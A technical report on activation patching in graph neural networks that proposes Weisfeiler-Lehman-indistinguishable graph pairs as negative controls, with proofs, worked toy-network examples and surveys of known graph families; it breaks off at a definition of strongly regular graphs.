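# Weisfeiler-Lehman-indistinguishable graph pairs as controls for activation patching in graph neural networks

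## Activation patching, message passing and the Weisfeiler-Lehman test

Activation patching is a way to find which internal parts of a neural network cause a particular output. A researcher runs the network on one input and stores its activations, the numbers its internal units produce. The researcher then runs the network on a second input, replaces some of the activations with the stored ones, and measures how much the output changes. Most work on activation patching concerns language models, but the method applies to any network with internal states. This includes graph neural networks, which take as input a set of objects and the links between them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule.

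The Weisfeiler-Lehman test is much older than activation patching and message passing. Weisfeiler and Leman (also spelled Lehman) published it in 1968 as a fast check on whether two graphs differ. The test finds no difference between some graphs that do differ, and ordinary graph neural networks cannot tell those graphs apart either. These pairs are useful for patching because the experimenter knows in advance that a correct patch between them should not change the output.

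### How patching works

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the procedure with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model completes with "Rome". The experimenter first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites, for example, one layer's output with the saved values. If the score for "Paris" goes up, that layer carries some information about which landmark the prompt names. The run that supplies the activations is the donor run, and the run that the experimenter alters is the receiving run. The patch effect is the receiving run's output with the patch minus its output without it.

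Raw differences are hard to compare across prompts, so Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide by the gap between the two unpatched runs when they measure a difference in logits (the raw scores that the model later turns into probabilities):

$$\text{normalised effect} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{receiving}}}{m_{\text{donor}} - m_{\text{receiving}}}$$

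Here $m$ is the chosen measure of the output. The fraction is 0 when the patch has no effect and 1 when it carries over the whole difference. It is undefined when both unpatched runs give the same output. This is the case for the graph pairs, so the plain difference has to be used for them.

Patching can only detect what differs between the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of two prompts, one about which country Angela Merkel leads and the other about the same for Joe Biden. Patching between them finds components that handle the specific person but misses any that deal with political leaders in general. A researcher must therefore frame a behaviour as a contrasting pair of inputs before patching can begin, according to *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for this kind of work.

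The results also depend on seemingly minor details, such as how the prompt is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda patched the same layers of GPT-2 XL, an early language model, after corrupting the prompt either by adding random noise to the key words or by swapping them for similar words. Noise gave a peak two to five times as high as swapping did, and some of the clearest structure under one method was hardly visible under the other. An effect of zero is also ambiguous. If an output needs both component A and component B, restoring A alone in a corrupted run changes nothing even though A matters, while corrupting A alone in a clean run does break the behaviour.

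### Known answers

Laboratories address this kind of doubt with controls. A negative control is a case where the true effect is known to be zero, such as a blood test run on pure water, so a positive result means something is wrong with the procedure. A positive control is a case where the effect is known to be present, so a procedure that misses it is too weak.

Patching research has some positive controls. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, a program that automates the search for a circuit (the small part of a network that produces a given behaviour), and tested it against circuits that people had already worked out. Two of these were in tiny transformers, each compiled from a known algorithm, so the correct circuit was not in dispute. ACDC did poorly on both when it patched in activations from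 another input, but recovered the circuits perfectly when it patched in zeros. In a language model without a known algorithm, researchers could easily have mistaken the poor result for a real finding.

Negative controls are scarcer. *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability* (Fernandez-Boullon, 2026) compares the connections selected by a patching analysis with random and low-ranked ones. This is a sensible baseline for testing the ranking, but a random connection may well have a real effect, so it doesn't provide a case where the effect is known to be zero. In language models, such cases are mostly trivial, such as patching a run into itself.

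### Graphs and message passing

A graph $G = (V, E)$ consists of a finite set $V$ of nodes and a set $E$ of edges, each joining two nodes. The neighbours of a node $v$, written $N(v)$, are the nodes that share an edge with it. Two graphs are isomorphic if their nodes can be paired one-to-one so that two nodes share an edge in one graph exactly when their partners do in the other. An isomorphic copy is therefore the same graph with its nodes renumbered.

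A message-passing network keeps a state $h_v$, a list of numbers, for every node. It starts from whatever features the node comes with, or from a constant if there are none, and in each layer it updates every state by the same rule:

$$h_v^{(\ell+1)} = f_{\text{up}}^{(\ell)}\Big(h_v^{(\ell)},\ \bigoplus_{u \in N(v)} f_{\text{agg}}^{(\ell)}\big(h_u^{(\ell)}, a_{uv}\big)\Big)$$

The function $f_{\text{agg}}$ turns each neighbour's state, and any feature $a_{uv}$ of the connecting edge, into a message. The operator $\bigoplus$ combines the messages in a way that ignores their order, such as a sum, mean or maximum, and $f_{\text{up}}$ merges the result with the node's own state. Training determines both $f_{\text{agg}}$ and $f_{\text{up}}$. When the task requires a single output for the whole graph, a final step, the readout, combines all node states, again without regard to order. Renumbering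 the nodes therefore cannot change the output.

In a toy network, every node starts with state 1. Each node's new state is its own state plus the sum of its neighbours' states, and the readout adds up all the states. The network needs no training, and the arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand.

### The test, by hand

The simplest form of the Weisfeiler-Lehman test, 1-WL or colour refinement, does much the same with labels in place of numbers. Every node starts with the same colour. In each round a node receives a new colour that stands for its own old colour together with the multiset of its neighbours' old colours (a multiset is a list in which repeats count and order does not):

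$$c^{(i+1)}(v) = \text{Relabel}\big(c^{(i)}(v),\ \{\!\{c^{(i)}(u) : u \in N(v)\}\!\}\big)$$

Relabel gives different colours to different pairs. The procedure stops when a round splits no colour class, after at most as many rounds as there are nodes. To compare two graphs, one runs the procedure on both at once and counts how many nodes have each colour in each graph.

Two example graphs each have five nodes and five edges. In the first, nodes $a$, $b$ and $c$ form a triangle, and a path runs from $c$ through $d$ to $e$. The second is a square $p, q, r, s$ with a fifth node $t$ attached to $p$. All nodes start with the same colour, so in the first round a node's new colour depends only on its number of neighbours, and that number can name the colour.

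| Node | Neighbours | Colour after round 1 | Neighbours' colours going into round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b, c | 2 | 2, 3 |
| b | a, c | 2 | 2, 3 |
| c | a, b, d | 3 | 2, 2, 2 |
| d | c, e | 2 | 1, 3 |
| e | d | 1 | 2 |
| p | q, s, t | 3 | 1, 2, 2 |
| q | p, r | 2 | 2, 3 |
| r | q, s | 2 | 2, 2 |
| s | p, r | 2 | 2, 3 |
| t | p | 1 | 3 |

After round 1, both graphs have one node of colour 1, three of colour 2 and one of colour 3, so the test has not yet distinguished them. Round 2 does, because node $d$ has colour 2 and neighbours of colours 1 and 3, and no node in the square graph has this combination. Nodes $a$ and $b$ have the same colour in every round because swapping them leaves the graph unchanged.

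The toy network takes longer than the test to distinguish this pair. After two layers, its states are 10, 10, 13, 9, 5 on the first graph and 12, 10, 9, 10, 6 on the second. The lists differ, but both add up to 47, so the readout gives the same output. The totals differ only after a third layer, when they are 149 and 147. A particular network can therefore be weaker than 1-WL, and its internal states can differ even when its output is the same.

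No message-passing network, whatever its weights, can distinguish two graphs that 1-WL does not. This was established in 2019, and *Weisfeiler and Leman go Machine Learning* (Morris, Lipman and colleagues, 2023) surveys the results. Different colour counts prove that two graphs are not isomorphic, but non-isomorphic graphs can also have equal counts, and two such graphs are an indistinguishable pair. A standard example is a ring of six nodes paired with a graph made of two separate triangles. Every node in both graphs has two neighbours, so all twelve keep the same colour through every round. Random sampling will rarely produce an indistinguishable pair. Morris and colleagues cite an old result that in a random graph of $n$ nodes, with probability above $1 - n^{-1/7}$, all nodes have different colours after two rounds.

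### Colouring tuples

Stronger versions of the test colour ordered lists of $k$ nodes instead of single nodes. A list's first colour records which of its members coincide and which share an edge. In each round the test replaces members of the list, one position at a time, by every node $w$ of the graph, and collects the colours of the resulting lists. There are two ways to do the collecting, and the literature has not settled on names for them. For a pair $(u, v)$ they look like this:

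$$\text{2-WL:}\quad \{\!\{c(w,v) : w \in V\}\!\}\ \text{ and }\ \{\!\{c(u,w) : w \in V\}\!\}$$

$$\text{2-FWL:}\quad \{\!\{\big(c(w,v),\, c(u,w)\big) : w \in V\}\!\}$$

The first keeps two separate multisets, while the second keeps the two colours for each $w$ together and so records whether some $w$ is a neighbour of both $u$ and $v$. If $u$ and $v$ are adjacent, this shows whether the edge between them lies in a triangle, which is enough to distinguish the two triangles from the six-node ring. The F stands for "folklore". According to *A Short Tutorial on The Weisfeiler-Lehman Test And Its Variants* (2022), this name is a recent addition to an algorithm that Cai, Fürer and Immerman had studied long before.

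*A Survey on The Expressive Power of Graph Neural Networks* (2020) lists how the versions compare:

- 1-WL and 2-WL distinguish the same pairs of graphs.
- $(k-1)$-FWL and $k$-WL distinguish the same pairs for every $k$ above 2, so 2-FWL equals 3-WL.
- From $k = 2$ upwards, each step from $k$-WL to $(k+1)$-WL gains some pairs.

The term "$k$-WL" refers to different tests in different papers. Theoretical computer scientists often use it for what this report calls $k$-FWL, and Morris and colleagues call the weaker version "oblivious $k$-WL". A claim in the literature that "2-WL fails" on a pair of graphs may therefore refer to a test no stronger than 1-WL or to one a full step above it.

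### Patching without positions

In text, tokens from two runs can be matched by position if the prompts are equally long, so Zhang and Nanda replace key words only with others of the same token length. Nodes have no such positions. As *Lost in Tokenization* (2026), a study of ways to feed graphs to transformers, points out, graphs generally lack a canonical ordering, and a node's number in a data file is arbitrary. The experimenter therefore has to decide which donor node corresponds to which receiving node.

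Matching nodes badly between the two graphs can produce a patch effect by itself. In the two-layer toy network, for example, the receiving graph can be the triangle with a tail, and the donor an isomorphic copy in which the node at the end of the tail has the number that $c$ has in the receiving graph. Patching that one node by number after the first layer lowers the state of $c$ from 4 to 2. Node $c$ enters the output four times, once through itself and once through each of its three neighbours, so the output falls from 47 to 39. The patch effect is −8 even though the graphs are isomorphic.

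Edges also complicate patching. In a text transformer, replacing the activations at every position in one layer makes the rest of the run identical to the donor run. A message-passing network, however, uses the graph's edges, which are not activations, in every layer. If all the node states are replaced, the later layers still pass messages along the receiving graph's edges, so the output may match neither run. This is a state patch, whereas a structure swap makes the later layers use the donor graph's edges. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) observes that the circuits researchers find in language models already depend on how they define the model's components and which ones they intervene on. On graphs, researchers must also choose how to pair nodes and how to treat edges.

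### What researchers have patched so far

He, Jenne and colleagues (2026), in *MINAR*, avoid both difficulties by never changing the graph. Their toolbox, published in February 2026 and to their knowledge the first automated circuit search for graph neural networks, pairs each input graph with a corrupted twin that has the same nodes and edges and differs only in its node and edge features. Every node then corresponds to itself. The toolbox does not patch in full, which would take a separate run for each connection in the network. It uses attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a patch from a gradient. Since the same neuron has a separate activation at every node, He and colleagues average over nodes to obtain one score for the connection from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$:

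$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{v \in V} \big(z_i'^{\,v} - z_i^{\,v}\big)^{\top}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial \psi_j}\, \mathcal{L}\big(\Phi_v(G), \Phi_v(G')\big)$$

The bracket is the change in neuron $i$'s activation at node $v$ between the clean graph $G$ and its twin $G'$. The derivative measures how much a small change in neuron $j$ changes the loss $\mathcal{L}$ between the two outputs at $v$. The toolbox takes the absolute value only after averaging over nodes and then over graphs, so a connection with positive effects at some nodes and negative effects at others can score near zero.

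Their first test was a two-layer network that computes shortest distances from a source node. The source starts with the value 0 and every other node with 1,000. In the corrupted twin, these values are reversed and all edge weights are zero. The toolbox recovered a circuit of 10 of the 18,240 connections between neurons, which is the minimum predicted by earlier theory. On test graphs of up to 200 nodes, the circuit alone had a loss of 0.0545, compared with 0.0578 for the full network, and removing it raised the loss to about 21,871. This is a good positive control because the right answer was known from theory beforehand.

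Keeping the edges fixed becomes a limitation in the second test. He and colleagues trained one network on seven graph tasks, two of which depend only on graph structure: finding nodes whose removal would disconnect the graph, and finding edges whose removal would do so. The input for these two tasks is the graph and an arbitrary position number for each node, and the corruption removes the position numbers. The structure that determines the correct answer is the same in both runs, so scores from such a pair can show how the network uses the position numbers but not how it responds to differences in structure. He and colleagues mention in an appendix that one could perturb the structure instead, particularly for these two tasks, but they don't pursue the idea.

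*Discovering Mechanisms in Tokenized Graph Transformers*, a workshop paper by Shin, Jeong and Han (2026), applies activation patching to a different kind of model, a transformer that receives a graph as a sequence of tokens, one for each node and each edge. The design follows *Pure Transformers are Powerful Graph Learners* (2022), which gives each node its own vector, at right angles to all the others, so that an edge token can identify the two nodes it joins. Shin and colleagues used patching and linear probes (simple classifiers trained on the internal states) to study degree counting, ring membership and shortest-path distance. The conference abstract reports that the model determines ring membership by gathering evidence about nodes outside rings, without a circuit that detects cycles, and that its distance computation runs through a single attention head that copies adjacency information.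 The version on the authors' institute page adds that attention heads had more clearly defined roles when training shuffled the order of the nodes.

In a model of this type, the edges are part of the token sequence, so a patch can carry graph structure from one run to another. Matching nodes between the runs remains a problem. Attention also connects every token with every other, so the 1-WL limit on message-passing networks does not automatically apply, and patching between an indistinguishable pair is not guaranteed to have zero effect.

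For a purely structural task on a message-passing network, then, the two runs have to use different graphs, with a chosen pairing of nodes under which some edges don't match. A nonzero patch effect may come from the network's computation, the pairing or a fault in the code. Patching between isomorphic copies would catch some faults, but it doesn't test patching between graphs with mismatched edges. A 1-WL-indistinguishable pair does, and the patch effect is still provably zero as long as the paired nodes have the same final 1-WL colour. No published study appears to have used such a pair as a control for activation patching.

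## Why every patch between an indistinguishable pair must have zero effect

The zero effect follows from a limit on message-passing networks: they cannot distinguish anything that 1-WL cannot. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018) proved this for whole graphs in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*. Morris, Ritzert and colleagues (2018) proved it for single nodes in *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural*, showing that if two nodes have the same colour after $t$ rounds of 1-WL, they have the same state after $t$ layers, for every choice of weights. Patching depends on the result for nodes, because a patch replaces node states, and equal outputs do not guarantee equal states. Neither paper discusses patching, but the consequences for it follow in a few lines.

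### A ring and two triangles

A six-node ring with nodes numbered 1 to 6 has edges 1-2, 2-3, 3-4, 4-5, 5-6 and 6-1. Removing edges 3-4 and 6-1 and adding 3-1 and 6-4 turns the ring into two separate triangles, one on nodes 1, 2 and 3 and the other on nodes 4, 5 and 6. The two graphs share four of their six edges.

Every node has two neighbours, so in the toy network every state is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 after one layer and 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 after two. The readout adds six nines and gives 54 for both graphs. Patching node 1 of the ring after the first layer replaces a 3 with a 3, so the output stays at 54.

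This doesn't depend on the toy network's simple arithmetic. In the ring, node 1's state comes from nodes 2 and 6, whose states come from nodes 1 and 3 and from nodes 5 and 1. In the triangle, it comes from nodes 2 and 3, whose states come from nodes 1 and 3 and from nodes 1 and 2. A walk around the triangle returns to its start after three steps, but the states don't identify their nodes, so the network can't distinguish a return from a visit to a new node. If we draw either computation as a tree, each branch splits in two at every level. Corresponding nodes therefore have the same tree in both graphs, as *A Theoretical Comparison of Graph Neural Network Extensions* (2022) points out for another such pair.

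### Equal colours imply equal states

The proof is short. Run 1-WL on two graphs $G$ and $H$ at once until no round splits a colour class, and write $c(v)$ for the final colour of node $v$. Two nodes with the same final colour then have two things in common:

- They have the same input features. The features determine the starting colours, and a round never merges two colours, because each new colour records the old one.
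- Their neighbours have the same multiset of final colours. Otherwise another round would separate the two nodes, and the procedure would not have stopped.

The claim is that $c(v) = c(w)$ implies $h_v^{(\ell)} = h_w^{(\ell)}$ at every layer $\ell$. At layer 0 the states are the input features, so the claim holds. Now suppose that it holds at layer $\ell$, and take two nodes $v$ and $w$ with the same final colour. Their own states are equal. Their neighbours can also be paired so that partners have the same colour and therefore, by assumption, the same state:

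$$\{\!\{h_u^{(\ell)} : u \in N(v)\}\!\} = \{\!\{h_u^{(\ell)} : u \in N(w)\}\!\}$$

The layer applies the same functions to the same inputs at $v$ and $w$, so $v$ and $w$ also have equal states at layer $\ell + 1$. By induction, the claim holds at every layer.

The argument assumes only that all nodes in the network share the same functions and that the order of a node's neighbours doesn't matter. The result therefore holds for networks of any width or depth, with trained or random weights.

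In the 2018 paper, Morris and colleagues prove their version for nodes of a single graph. It also holds for two graphs, because they can be treated as one disconnected graph with no messages passing between the parts. Their example is a graph made up of a triangle and a separate square, in which all seven nodes have the same colour. Replacing the state of a triangle node with that of a square node has no effect, even within one run on this graph.

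The theorem sets an upper limit, and many networks fall below it. The aggregation and update functions correspond to 1-WL's relabelling, but *A Survey on The Expressive Power of Graph Neural Networks* notes that they can map different inputs to the same result. Xu and colleagues proved that a network with enough layers reaches the limit if these functions and the readout always map different inputs to different results. They designed the graph isomorphism network (GIN), which sums the neighbours' states, to meet this condition.

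Networks that average the states of each node's neighbours can distinguish far fewer graphs than the Weisfeiler-Lehman test. If every node starts with the same features, the average is the same at every node that has neighbours, in every graph. Xu and colleagues tested this on graphs of Reddit discussions with identical inputs at all nodes. Averaging networks scored 50.0% on a two-class task and 20.0% on a five-class task, no better than guessing, while a simple summing network scored 90.0% and 55.1%. In an averaging network with identical inputs, patches between almost any two graphs have zero effect, however badly the code pairs the nodes, so a zero on an indistinguishable pair is no evidence that the code works.

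### From equal states to zero effects

In an indistinguishable pair, each colour occurs equally often in both graphs. The experimenter can therefore choose a colour-preserving matching $\pi$, which pairs each node $v$ of the receiving graph with its own partner $\pi(v)$ of the same colour in the donor graph. If the colour classes have $n_1, n_2, \dots$ nodes in each graph, there are $n_1! \times n_2! \times \cdots$ such matchings. All nodes in the ring and the two triangles have the same colour, so all 720 pairings qualify.

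If $S$ is the set of patched nodes and $J$ the set of patched neurons, a state patch at layer $\ell$ is

$$h_v^{(\ell)}[J] \;\leftarrow\; h_{\pi(v)}^{(\ell)}[J] \qquad \text{for every } v \in S$$

By the theorem, the patched-in activations equal the ones they replace, so the next layer receives the same input as it would without the patch, and the rest of the run is unchanged. This holds for every layer, every set of nodes and every set of neurons. It also holds for patches at several layers in one run, because each patch leaves the run unchanged for the next. Hidden units inside the update function have the same inputs in both runs, so patching them has no effect either. The effect is zero whether it is measured on the output for the whole graph, the output at one node or a single logit.

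One small pair provides many tests. If each graph has six nodes and the network has three layers of 64 neurons, there are 1,152 activations to patch, and the correct effect is zero for each of them and for every combination.

The matching matters once a graph has more than one colour. Attaching one extra node, a leaf, to each node of the ring and the triangles gives two larger graphs that are still indistinguishable, each with six leaves and six inner nodes. After one layer of the toy network, inner nodes have state 4 and leaves have state 2, and the output after two layers is 120 for both graphs. Patching an inner node with the state of another inner node changes nothing. Patching it with the state of a leaf lowers its state from 4 to 2 and the output from 120 to 112, because that state enters the output four times.

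*On the Expressive Power of Subgraph Graph Neural Networks* (Chen, Zhang and Wang, 2025) states a related result for networks in which each node receives the whole subgraph within $k$ steps of it. These networks can distinguish some graphs that 1-WL cannot, so the paper compares them with a test strengthened in the same way. If this test fails to distinguish two graphs, then for each such network, one graph can be renumbered so that the node outputs agree. This renumbering could differ between networks, but the theorem also covers a fixed numbering. If node $i$ has the same colour in both graphs for every $i$, each network gives node $i$ the same output in both. An experimenter can therefore fix the pairing in advance by matching nodes one-to-one with nodes of the same colour under the stronger test, and this pairing works for all weights.

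### Attribution scores

Gradient-based estimates of patch effects are zero for the same reason. He and colleagues use a score that multiplies the difference between two activations by a gradient. This difference is zero between nodes of the same colour, so every term is zero before any averaging over nodes, provided the gradient is finite.

With some losses, though, this check can't detect wrongly paired nodes. A differentiable loss that is smallest when the two runs have equal outputs, such as the squared difference, has zero gradient at that point. An indistinguishable pair always has equal outputs, so the score is zero even if the code has paired the wrong nodes. In the example with leaves, wrongly pairing an inner node with a leaf gives an activation difference of −2, but multiplying it by the zero gradient still gives zero. The gradient of the output itself is 4 for an inner node after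 the first layer, so using it instead gives a score of −8, and the mistake is visible. An unsquared distance has no gradient at zero, so the code may return an undefined value.

### Swapping the edges

A full structure swap replaces the receiving graph's edges with the donor's, translated through the matching $\pi$. In the later layers, node $v$ therefore receives messages from the nodes whose partners are neighbours of $\pi(v)$. When the swap begins, each node's state equals its partner's state in the donor run, so the remaining layers compute the same states as the donor run. The donor run and the receiving run have the same output, so the effect is zero, with or without a state patch at the same layer.

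An experimenter can also swap the edges for only one layer. The states after that layer are the same in the donor and receiving runs, so returning to the original edges changes nothing. Each layer can therefore use either graph's edges. If the toy network uses the ring's edges in the first layer and the triangles' edges in the second, the states are still 3 and then 9, and the output is still 54.

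Patching a node's combined incoming messages also has no effect. In the second layer of the toy network, these messages sum to 6 at every node of both graphs. Other networks give different sums, but the sums are still equal at nodes of the same colour. A single message, however, may have no counterpart under the node matching. For example, the ring has a message from node 4 to node 3, but the triangles have no edge between those nodes. The experimenter can instead pair the neighbours of $v$ with the neighbours of $\pi(v)$ by colour, separately for each node, so that each message has a counterpart with the same value.

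Because the combined messages agree, swapping the neighbourhoods of only some nodes also leaves every state unchanged. For example, node 3 can receive messages from nodes 1 and 2, as in the triangles, while all other nodes keep their neighbours from the ring. Node 1 then sends a message to node 3 but receives none from it, yet every state is still 3 after the first layer and 9 after the second.

Swapping single edges, however, can have an effect. Suppose the experimenter replaces edge 3-4 with 3-1, in both directions, but leaves edge 6-1 in place. This creates a third graph, a triangle on nodes 1, 2 and 3 with a tail that runs from node 1 through nodes 6 and 5 to node 4. Node 1 now has three neighbours and node 4 has one, so 1-WL distinguishes this graph from both of the others after a single round. The toy network shows the difference after two layers:

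| Edges used | States of nodes 1 to 6 after layer 1 | States after layer 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring in both layers | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 54 |
| Triangles in both layers | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 54 |
| Third graph in both layers | 4, 3, 3, 2, 3, 3 | 13, 10, 10, 5, 8, 10 | 56 |
| Ring, then third graph | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 12, 9, 9, 6, 9, 9 | 54 |

The effect of 2 in the third row is real and doesn't indicate a fault. In the last row the states differ but happen to add up to 54, so a different readout could give a nonzero effect. The guarantee of zero effect therefore doesn't hold when a researcher replaces edges one at a time to find out which ones matter, even though the original graphs are an indistinguishable pair.

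### Conditions for the zero

*Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (Navuluru, Das et al., 2026) lists the exact conditions under which 1-WL limits a network. Messages travel only between neighbours, and each message's weight depends only on the 1-WL colours of the two nodes, through a rule shared by all graphs. All nodes use the same functions to form messages, combine them and update states, and these functions have no separate access to the edges or to global graph statistics. The input contains no node identifiers, and the readout depends only on the multiset of final node states.

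An experiment also has to exclude randomness and any influence from other graphs in the same batch. In practice, the experimenter needs to check the following:

| Condition | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Paired nodes have equal input features | The states already differ before the first layer |
| Aggregation and readout ignore order | The result depends on how the data file lists the nodes |
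| Colours determine the edge weights | A weight based on triangle counts differs between the ring and the triangles |
| No node identifiers | Nodes of the same colour start with different states |
| No random features or random sampling | The two runs draw different values |
| No outside statistics of the graph | An added number can reveal which graph it is |
| Dropout is off | Each run removes different activations at random |
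| Normalisation is in evaluation mode | The result depends on the other graphs in the batch |

Some graphs have features on their edges, such as the bond types in a molecule. The proof still works for these graphs if 1-WL records the edge feature together with each neighbour's colour. The experimenter then has to use this extended test to check that the pair is indistinguishable, because two molecules can have the same colour counts when the test ignores bond types but different counts when it includes them.

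Node identifiers can break the guarantee without changing the unpatched outputs. Suppose each node in the toy network starts with its own number, from 1 to 6, as its state. After two layers the readout is 189 for both the ring and the triangles, because every node has two neighbours and each layer triples the total. But the individual states differ. After the first layer, node 1 has state 1 + 2 + 6 = 9 in the ring and 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 in the triangle. Patching only this node lowers the ring's output from 189 to 180, whereas patching all six nodes leaves it at 189. Equal outputs are therefore not enough to show that a pair is a valid control for a given network.

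Random sampling can also make a patch's effect nonzero. *Random Search Neural Networks for Efficient and Expressive Graph Learning* (Ito, Koutra and Wiens, 2025) describes networks that process random searches through a graph instead of passing messages between neighbours. Their average output doesn't depend on how the nodes are numbered, but two runs on the same graph can give different results. Averaging over many runs would remove the randomness but wouldn't restore the zero effect, because with enough searches on sparse graphs, these networks can approximate any continuous function of the graph, including one that distinguishes the ring from the triangles.

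Batch normalisation rescales each neuron by its mean and spread. In training mode these come from the current batch, so the same graph can have different states in different batches. In evaluation mode the network uses stored values, which are the same for every graph. Even when all the conditions hold, rounding can produce tiny differences because a computer may add the same numbers in a different order.

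### Attention, degree normalisation and virtual nodes

*Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) divides graph neural networks into three broad types, one of which uses attention, and notes that none of them can exceed 1-WL. In a graph attention network, the weight of a message depends on the states of its sender and receiver, and the layer divides each weight by the total over the receiver's neighbours. Two nodes of the same colour have equal states and neighbours with the same multiset of states, so they have the same weights and the same total. In the ring and the triangles, where all states are equal, each node's two neighbours have equal weight.

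Graph convolutional networks (GCNs) scale each message according to how many neighbours the sender and the receiver have. Colours determine these numbers, so the proof still applies. The version of the theorem that compares round $t$ with layer $t$ does not, because a single GCN layer uses the neighbour counts of a node's neighbours, which affect the colours only in the second round. The triangle with a tail and the square with an attached node, which 1-WL distinguishes only after two rounds, show the difference. A usual form of the scaling divides a message between $u$ and $v$ by $\sqrt{(d_u + 1)(d_v + 1)}$, where $d$ is the number of neighbours, and includes a message from each node to itself. With all inputs and weights set to 1, one layer gives node $d$ in the tail the state

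$$\frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{12}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{6}} \approx 1.03$$

No node of the square graph has this state. When patching layer k, the experimenter should therefore match nodes by their final colours, not by their colours after k rounds.

Some designs add a virtual node connected to every other node, so that information can cross the whole graph in two layers. Its state depends on the multiset of all node states, which is the same for both graphs because the colour counts agree. The virtual node therefore has the same state in both runs and sends the same messages back. Adding a virtual node to each graph gives another indistinguishable pair, in which the two virtual nodes are partners. The same reasoning applies to attention between all nodes of a graph, as long as the network has no additional information about their positions.

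The effect would no longer be guaranteed to be zero if the virtual node also carried a number computed directly from the edges. Navuluru and colleagues give the example of the trace of $A^3$, where $A$ is the table of ones and zeros that records which nodes share an edge. The trace is six times the number of triangles in the graph. Giving it to every node lets an otherwise ordinary network distinguish two six-node graphs that 1-WL cannot: a triangular prism, and a graph in which each of three nodes shares an edge with each of the other three. The trace is 0 for the ring and 12 for the two triangles.

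## Choosing a pair: regular graphs and other known families

Two properties determine what an indistinguishable pair can test: the strongest version of the Weisfeiler-Lehman test that cannot distinguish the two graphs, and the number of colours among their nodes. The first determines which networks must show a zero patch effect. The best-known pairs consist of regular graphs, in which every node has the same number of neighbours. If all their nodes have the same input, they also have the same colour, so the control cannot detect nodes that the code has paired wrongly.

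Experimenters usually have to take an indistinguishable pair from a known family, because ordinary data contain few such pairs. Flora, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Truncated Positional Encodings for Graph Neural Networks*, point out that 1-WL distinguishes most graphs in many real-world benchmarks. *Breaking the Limits of Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (2021) compared all 11,117 connected graphs with eight nodes, which form more than 61 million pairs, and found only 312 pairs that 1-WL fails to distinguish. Since 3-WL distinguishes all 312, a pair on which it fails must consist of larger graphs.

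### Small regular pairs

Any two regular graphs with the same number of nodes and the same number of neighbours per node have equal colour counts, since no round can split the single starting colour. The smallest such pair is the six-node ring and the graph made of two separate triangles. They differ in both triangle count and connectedness, so if a stronger network separates them, it isn't clear which difference it used.

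The other six-node pair from the previous section, the triangular prism and $K_{3,3}$, which joins each of three nodes to each of the other three, avoids this problem. Both graphs are connected, but the prism has two triangles and $K_{3,3}$ has none. Yang (2026) notes in *On the Expressive Power of Implicit Line-Graph Higher-Order Weisfeiler-Leman* that 3-WL separates them. Yang also pairs an eight-node ring with two separate squares. Neither graph contains a triangle, so this pair suits a network that already receives triangle counts.

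Circulant skip-link (CSL) graphs are larger. *Equivariant Subgraph Aggregation Networks* (2021) uses CSL$(n, k)$ for a ring of $n$ nodes in which node $i$ shares edges with $i \pm 1$ and $i \pm k$, counted around the ring. Every node has four neighbours. *Relational Pooling for Graph Representations* (Murphy, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of CSL$(11, 2)$ and CSL$(11, 3)$, which 1-WL cannot distinguish. CSL$(11, 2)$ has 11 triangles, such as nodes 0, 1 and 2, while CSL$(11, 3)$ has none.

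But different skip lengths can produce the same graph. On the 11-node ring, multiplying every node number by 4 turns steps of 1 into steps of 4, and steps of 3 into steps of 12, which are the same as steps of 1, so skips of 3 and 4 give isomorphic graphs. The standard CSL dataset avoids such duplicates by using 41 nodes and skips of 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 9, 11, 12, 13 and 16. However, it includes each of the ten graphs in 15 different numberings, so two graphs drawn at random from its 150 are isomorphic about 9% of the time. Only skip 2 produces triangles, so a triangle count distinguishes only 9 of the 45 pairs of different graphs.

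### EXP

The graphs in the EXP dataset are not regular. Abboud, Ceylan and colleagues (2020), in *The Surprising Power of Graph Neural Networks with Random Node Initialization*, built the dataset's 600 pairs from logical formulas, with each graph encoding one formula. In each pair, one formula is satisfiable (some assignment of true and false makes it true) and the other is not. Each node represents a literal or a disjunction, and the network receives this type as a feature. 1-WL cannot distinguish the graphs in any pair. Abboud and colleagues write that 2-WL can, but their 2-WL is 3-WL in the naming convention used here.

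The 600 pairs provide less variety than their number suggests. *An Empirical Study of Realized GNN Expressiveness* (Wang and Zhang, 2024) reports that the graphs have 33 to 73 nodes and that each consists of a core and a separate planar component. Both graphs in a pair have the same planar component, and there are only three substantially different pairs of cores. If the experimenter matches the planar components to each other, patches there only test isomorphic copies, so only patches in the core are informative.

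Abboud and colleagues also made a variant, CEXP, in which they added a few edges to half of the satisfiable graphs so that 1-WL can distinguish them from their partners. The modified pairs could serve as positive controls of similar size and appearance, but they are not valid negative controls.

### Strongly regular graphs

A network that stores a state for every pair of nodes can be as powerful as 3-WL, and a negative control for it needs a pair on which 3-WL fails. Strongly regular graphs are the usual choice. Four numbers $(v, k, \lambda, \mu)$ describe such a graph:

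- $v$ is the number of nodes.
- $k$ is the number of neighbours of each node.
- $\lambda$ is the number of common neighbours of any two adjacent nodes.
- $\mu$ is the number of common neighbours of any two non-adjacent nodes.

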